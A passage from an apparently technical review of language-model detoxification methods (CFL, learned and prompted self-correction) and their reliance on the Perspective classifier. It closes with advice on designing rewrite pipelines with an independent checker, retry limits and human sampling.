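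CFL then scores a whole sentence by adding up its tokens' effects or taking the largest one. This is fast, but like CondBERT's word weights, it would probably miss hostile combinations of harmless words, such as "Foreigners out". The word "causal" can also mislead, because the method estimates what causes the classifier's score, which may differ from what makes a sentence hostile.

Madhavan and colleagues used these scores to train two small language models. For Meta's OPT, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 23.7% to 12.0%. For toxic openings, the share stayed at 96.6%, and average toxicity fell only from 0.608 to 0.606. All these figures come from Perspective, with no human evaluation.

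Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained a corrector model to revise another model's output. They trained it on pairs of outputs in which one had a better Perspective score than the other, favouring pairs with a large improvement and similar wording. The corrector then revised each new output up to three times.

The share of openings for which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, and the text remained almost as fluent. Telling the corrector which kind of toxicity to reduce, such as profanity or attacks on identity, lowered the figure to 2.0%. The same corrector cut the rate for the much larger GPT-3 from 18.2% to 2.5%. But Perspective provided both the training signal and the final measurement, as it had for DExperts. Human readers might have found a smaller reduction, though this one is too large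 to dismiss.

In a later study, *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 could correct itself without training for the task. Krishna asked the model to complete offensive sentences without toxicity, then to evaluate its answer and write a less toxic one, seven times in a row. Most of the improvement came early. After the first correction, average toxicity on Perspective's scale had fallen from 0.31 to 0.18, or from 0.27 to 0.17 when the model answered with more randomness. About 70% of the answers became less toxic, but 10% became more toxic, and this second group grew with further corrections.

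Some sentences stayed toxic throughout. The instructions required GPT-3.5 to repeat the original opening, and one opening contained an obscene insult, so the full sentence still scored above 0.7 after seven corrections, even though the model had identified the offending word. Under those rules, no number of retries could have detoxified the sentence.

A pipeline can also measure the wrong text. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a polite sentence about frustration with people in Denmark, followed by a "completion" that still began with the original abuse. Krishna reports that toxicity fell from above 0.8 to 0.1, but the 0.1 score seems to fit only the polite sentence. A pipeline should therefore check exactly the text it will publish.

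### Designing a pipeline around these errors

Before rewriting a text, a pipeline should decide whether the text has a clean version worth publishing, as DID does. The last worked example suggests that this can matter more than the retry limit, because most of the toxic rewrites accepted on later tries come from non-detoxifiable texts. People should also check a sample of the refusals.

The classifier can guide the edits, but a different model should decide whether to accept the result. Ideally, the second model would be trained on different data, see the surrounding conversation, and follow a written definition of toxicity that covers polite demands and stereotypes.

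The second checker stays independent only if the pipeline doesn't use it to choose between rewrites. HSPD used Detoxify to make that choice. Even a pass-or-fail result can compromise the checker's independence if every failure triggers another rewrite, because the retries then favor text that the checker misses. It is safer to use the guiding classifier for retries and send only the final version to the independent checker. A text that fails should go to a person or be deleted.

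Developers can set the retry limit by recording which try produced each accepted rewrite and having people read a sample from each try to see when the toxic share becomes too high. With the numbers in the retry table, an operator who would tolerate a toxic share of up to 20% on any one try would stop after two tries.

People also need to read a random sample of everything the pipeline accepts. If 7.3% of a large stream of accepted texts is toxic, the same share as in the first worked case, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 toxic texts, and the estimated share would usually be within four percentage points of the true one. If readers find no toxic texts in a sample of 300, the true share is probably below 1%.

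A second sample, taken after the guiding classifier but before the independent checker, would show how often the two models make the same mistakes. In the first worked case, 200 texts from that point would include about 40 toxic ones. If the independent checker passes 12 of the toxic texts, its miss rate on them is 30%, as the developer hoped. If it passes 32, its miss rate is 80%, and the second check reduces the toxic share only from 20% to about 17%.
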